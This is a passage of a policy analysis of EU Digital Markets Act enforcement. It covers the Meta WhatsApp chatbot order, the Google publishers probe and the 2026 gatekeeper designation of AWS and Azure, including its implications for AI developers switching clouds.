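Some conduct by designated gatekeepers falls outside the DMA's duties. Meta prohibited AI providers from offering their assistants through WhatsApp, and later replaced the ban with fees. WhatsApp is a designated service, but the messaging interoperability duty in Article 7 benefits other messaging services, and the fair access duty in Article 6(12) covers only app stores, search engines and social networks. The Commission could perhaps extend Article 6(12) to messaging by delegated act, but it would need to conduct a market investigation first.

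The Commission used competition law instead. In February 2026 it notified Meta that it might impose interim measures, which are temporary orders to prevent serious and irreparable harm while an investigation continues. It sent further charges in April, and on 9 June it ordered Meta to keep WhatsApp open to rival chatbots, according to Digital Journal's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). Meta had argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them and that its fees restored meaningful access. The Commission rejected these arguments and required Meta to restore the earlier terms, including free service messages, for up to three years, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The order came four months after the first warning, which is faster than either Google specification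 proceeding, so competition law is not always slower. However, the order is provisional and applies to only one company.

The other case is an antitrust investigation, announced by the Commission on 9 December 2025, into whether Google uses publishers' content for AI without appropriate compensation, and whether publishers can refuse only by giving up their place in Google Search. The Commission does not appear to have announced a decision. The DMA's rule on self-preferencing covers ranking, not payment. Some publishers believe that Article 6(12) already entitles them to fair terms for their content. The gatekeepers deny this, and in its review the Commission promised only to keep monitoring the market.

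## Cloud computing: from market investigations to the designation of Amazon and Microsoft

Cloud computing was on the DMA's list of core platform services from the start, so it did not have the classification problem that chatbots have. But no provider notified the Commission that it met the user thresholds, so the Commission eventually used qualitative designation. On 8 December 2026 it designated Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure.

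### Why the user thresholds missed the cloud

The large cloud providers sell mainly to companies, and the DMA's rules for counting users suit that business poorly. Under the annex, a provider's end users are those who used its cloud services at least once in the month in return for some form of payment. Customers count as business users only if they host their own cloud services with the provider. If two million people use a bank's mobile app that runs on AWS, they probably don't count as AWS's end users, because they deal with the bank, not Amazon. The bank may not count as a business user either, because it sells banking, not cloud services.

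Even the users who qualify are hard to count individually, because much of the providers' business comes through enterprise contracts, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Cloud Services Face Scrutiny Under the Digital Markets Act* (Kirkwood, 2025). Respondents to the review raised similar concerns.

No company had been designated a gatekeeper for cloud services, which looked odd in such a concentrated market. Kirkwood puts the combined EU share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at more than 65%. European providers' share fell from 26% to 10% between 2017 and 2020, according to Francesco Bonfiglio, the former chief executive of the European cloud association Gaia-X. The Commission could have rewritten the counting rules by delegated act, but it would have needed a defensible way to count people like the bank's customers. It investigated the two largest providers instead.

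### From investigation to designation

On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened separate designation investigations into AWS and Azure, and a third investigation into whether the DMA can deal with unfair practices in cloud computing. The European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) described the cloud as crucial for developing AI. EU leaders were meeting in Berlin that day for a summit on digital sovereignty, roughly the aim of making Europe less dependent on foreign technology. The Dutch competition authority ACM, which had already studied the cloud market, formed a joint investigation team with the Commission, the first time the two had worked together in this way.

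Microsoft initially said it was ready to contribute. An AWS spokesperson argued that designation would risk stifling invention and raising costs for European companies, according to The Star's *EU probes Amazon, Microsoft's cloud services for potential curbs* (2025).

The Commission sent Amazon and Microsoft its preliminary findings on 25 June 2026, about a month after the six-month target. By early October it had a draft decision and planned to adopt it in November, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*. It adopted the decision on 8 December, three weeks after the 12-month target. Both companies have until June 2027 to comply, according to El Folio's *La UE pone bajo vigilancia la nube de Amazon y Microsoft* (2026).

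### The Commission's reasons

The December decision confirmed the June findings, which the Commission summarised in the press release *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). The findings address each of the three conditions for designation.

Impact was the easiest criterion to show. The Commission took Amazon's and Microsoft's existing gatekeeper status for other services as proof of their significant impact, and added that AWS and Azure have significant turnover of their own.

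The Commission began its assessment of the gateway condition with size. AWS is the largest cloud service in the EU and Azure the second largest. El Folio cites Statista figures for early 2026 that give AWS 28% of the worldwide market for cloud infrastructure, Azure 21% and Google Cloud 14%. The Commission also found that both companies have "vast and entrenched user bases", and that their capacity and investment seem to have significantly outpaced those of competitors. But a large service isn't necessarily a gateway, and much of the case therefore depends on how hard it is for customers to leave.

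The Commission found that AWS and Azure appear to benefit from lock-in and high switching costs. A company that builds an application with AWS's own tools may have to adapt its software and reorganise its data before it can move, and each additional AWS tool adds to the work. The difficulty of leaving also weakens the company's position when it negotiates prices. PPC Land's *EU opens cloud gatekeeper probes for Amazon and Microsoft* reports that Australia's competition authority has identified similar risks, including technical barriers and high egress fees (charges for moving data out of a cloud).

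AI strengthened the case further because, in the Commission's view, the two companies' AI tools and partnerships have become a "decisive factor" when customers choose a cloud. The Commission did not name the partnerships, but Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic. A customer might choose Azure for its AI models and then buy storage, databases and security there too. AI is greatly increasing demand for cloud services, and AWS and Azure appear to keep much of the new demand within their own ecosystems.

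Independent AI developers are in a more awkward position than most cloud customers because the hyperscalers they depend on also sell competing AI products. Developers whose software is built on one provider's tools can't easily leave when prices rise or terms get worse.

As evidence that the companies' positions are durable, the Commission pointed to their many years of leadership. That alone would be weak evidence in a market that AI is changing quickly. The finding that AWS and Azure are retaining much of the AI demand also matters here because it suggests that AI is not eroding their position.

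### Whether the designation covers AI models

Customers can use AI models, including those from other developers, through AWS and Azure. The June findings refer to the two clouds as a whole and do not specify whether these models are part of the service, so it is unclear whether the designation covers them.

The DMA takes its definition of cloud computing from a 2016 directive, which defines it as a service that gives access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". Running a model in Amazon's data centres and letting customers send it requests plausibly fits that definition. If it does, the DMA's duties cover Amazon's hosting of the model, but not the model's outside developer or the same model hosted on a cloud that the Commission has not designated.

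Amazon or Microsoft could reply that a finished AI model is a separate service, not a computing resource. The Commission's reliance on AI tools as evidence does not settle the question, because a product can attract customers to a gateway without being part of it.

### The companies' objections

Amazon has announced that it will challenge the designation in the EU courts. An appeal does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so Amazon must comply by June 2027 unless a court orders otherwise.

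Amazon mainly argues that a cloud is not a gateway. Its paper *Why applying the DMA to cloud would regulate away EU competitiveness*, published before the decision, describes AWS as a supplier of technical building blocks. Amazon says it has no relationship with its customers' users and does not decide which businesses can reach which consumers. It adds that many customers use the cloud for internal work that involves no consumers, such as accounting or controlling a factory. *Clouded Judgment*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), accepts that cloud services are eligible for designation but argues that the Commission confused gatekeeping with size. Apple's iPadOS had also been designated on qualitative grounds, but ICLE considers the cloud cases the first to depend entirely on qualitative criteria, because cloud computing meets neither user threshold.

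This objection probably has the best chance in court. The Commission considers AWS and Azure essential intermediaries for companies that develop, run and expand digital services for consumers. That shows that these companies depend on AWS and Azure more clearly than it shows intermediation, since consumers don't find shops through AWS as they do through Google Search. However, EU legislators deliberately included cloud computing in the DMA's list of core platform services. If a gateway had to introduce consumers to businesses, hardly any cloud service could qualify, and a court may be reluctant to read the law in a way that makes that inclusion pointless.

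Amazon also denies that its position is entrenched. It cites a Deloitte figure that more than 70% of European customers use several cloud providers, and states that 85% of global IT spending still goes to systems on companies' own premises. Neither number is strong evidence against lock-in. A company can keep its email on Azure and its website on AWS without being able to move either. The on-premises figure covers all kinds of IT, and an AI developer that needs thousands of specialised chips may not realistically be able to run them itself. Competitors' new investment is better evidence for Amazon. The German provider STACKIT has announced an EUR 11 billion data centre, and specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius are expanding in Europe. These companies could make AI developers less dependent on the hyperscalers, although announced spending doesn't show that customers are switching.

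Amazon warns that designation could slow or redirect such investment because companies would not know which duties apply to them. The third investigation shows that this uncertainty is real, but Amazon does not estimate how much investment is at stake. Amazon also points out that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided not to designate AWS under a similar law. However, according to PPC Land, an earlier UK market investigation had recommended that the authority consider designating both AWS and Microsoft.

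Microsoft criticised the Commission for leaving out Google Cloud. Based on the June findings, the Commission would probably answer that it started with AWS and Azure because they are the two largest services in the EU and have led the market for many years. Google Cloud could also qualify, because qualitative designation is not limited to the top two services and Google has its own AI models and a large ecosystem. Microsoft's complaint about unequal treatment is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't justify exempting Azure, since the Commission could address it by opening an investigation into Google Cloud.

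The competition expert Christophe Carugati objected in 2025 that the DMA was becoming a political tool for supporting European industry. The Commission invited this criticism by repeatedly linking the investigations to Europe's "strategic autonomy". But a political motive would not make the designations unlawful if the evidence shows that the three conditions are met.

### Moving an AI application to another cloud

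To see the designation's practical effect, suppose a firm that sells a customer-service assistant running on AWS decides in July 2027 to move to a European provider. It has to copy its stored conversations and documents, end its contract, rewrite code that relies on AWS databases, and find a way to keep using the same AI model.

The DMA and the EU's Data Act could both help. The Data Act already regulates switching between cloud providers of any size.

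| Task | DMA duties on AWS from June 2027 | Data Act |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the data | Free, continuous, real-time access (Article 6(10)) | Right to export data, normally within 30 days after the notice period; no switching charges from 12 January 2027 |
| End the contract | No disproportionate termination conditions (Article 6(13)) | Notice period of at most two months |
| Adapt the code | No specific duty | Reasonable help to reach equivalent functions for basic infrastructure; open interfaces for other services |
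| Keep the same AI model | No specific duty | No right to have the model on the new cloud |

The firm relies on Article 6(10) because it uses AWS to serve its own customers, which makes it a business user. A firm whose assistant only helped its own staff would be an end user and would rely on a similar right to move data in Article 6(9). With real-time access, the firm could keep the data on both clouds up to date while it tests the new version, and then switch over without interrupting the service. The Data Act lets providers pass on the cost of data transfers when a customer uses two clouds side by side over a longer period, so the DMA's free access may go further in that case.

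If the firm had trained a custom version of a model on AWS, it might not be able to take that version with it. The firm's training examples are clearly its data, but the adjusted parameters of someone else's model may not be.

The DMA's biggest gap for customers switching clouds is in moving their code. Foo's *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules* lists interoperability among the obligations that designation would bring. But the DMA's main interoperability duty, Article 6(7), applies only to operating systems and virtual assistants, so it does not require AWS to make its databases work with a rival cloud. The Data Act is currently the more useful law for moving code.

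Article 6(2) of the DMA would stop Amazon from using the firm's non-public data to build a rival assistant. This protection could matter to AI developers even if they never leave AWS.

Amazon argues that the DMA duplicates the Data Act, and the two laws do overlap considerably on moving data and ending contracts. Since 2024, Amazon has also waived its transfer fees for customers who leave AWS entirely. But Kirkwood points out that the Data Act does not address bundling. The civil society group ARTICLE 19 has described how a hyperscaler can bundle its cloud with widely used software at prices that independent providers cannot match. Microsoft changed some of its licence terms in October 2022 after complaints, and the complainants then withdrew them, but Google filed another complaint in September 2024.

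The Data Act covers Google Cloud and European providers as well as AWS and Azure, and national authorities enforce it. The DMA's cloud duties bind only AWS and Azure, but the Commission enforces them itself and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

### The third investigation: whether the duties suit cloud computing

The gaps in the example are close to the subject of the third investigation. It does not target a particular provider. The Commission is examining four concerns:

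- obstacles to interoperability between clouds;
- limited or conditional access to data for business users;
- tying and bundling of services;
- imbalanced contract terms.

The European Commission held roundtables with experts on 1 July 2026 about technical features, the financial conditions of buying cloud services and other contract terms, according to its *Roundtables* (2026). It also planned to discuss these topics separately with all seven gatekeepers. The investigation is scheduled to take 18 months, and the final report is due by May 2027, about a month before AWS and Azure must comply with the existing duties.

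The report may lead to a delegated act that updates the duties for cloud services. On 30 November 2026, Dobler reported in *EU-Kommission will AWS und Azure als Gatekeeper zusätzliche Pflichten auferlegen* that the Commission wants to impose additional duties on AWS and Azure.

A delegated act could probably address part of each concern. The Commission could extend Article 6(7) to cloud computing, which would open features of AWS and Azure to other companies' services. This would help a rival database run well on AWS but would not necessarily make an application built for AWS run on another cloud. The Commission could also make the data access rules more precise for cloud customers and extend the fair access duty in Article 6(12) to address contract terms.

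Bundling looks harder to address. Article 5(8) prohibits a gatekeeper from making customers sign up for one core platform service in order to use another. Microsoft's Office software is not a core platform service, so the Commission would first have to extend the rule to other products. Even then, the rule would cover only requirements to sign up, whereas much of the concern is about discounts. Banning discounts that make it unattractive to buy from other suppliers might be a different kind of duty, which would need legislation.

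Any new duties will probably take effect after the existing ones start to apply. If the Commission publishes the report in May 2027 and adopts a delegated act straight away, Parliament and the Council will still have up to four months to object. The new rules would not bind Google Cloud unless the Commission designates it too.
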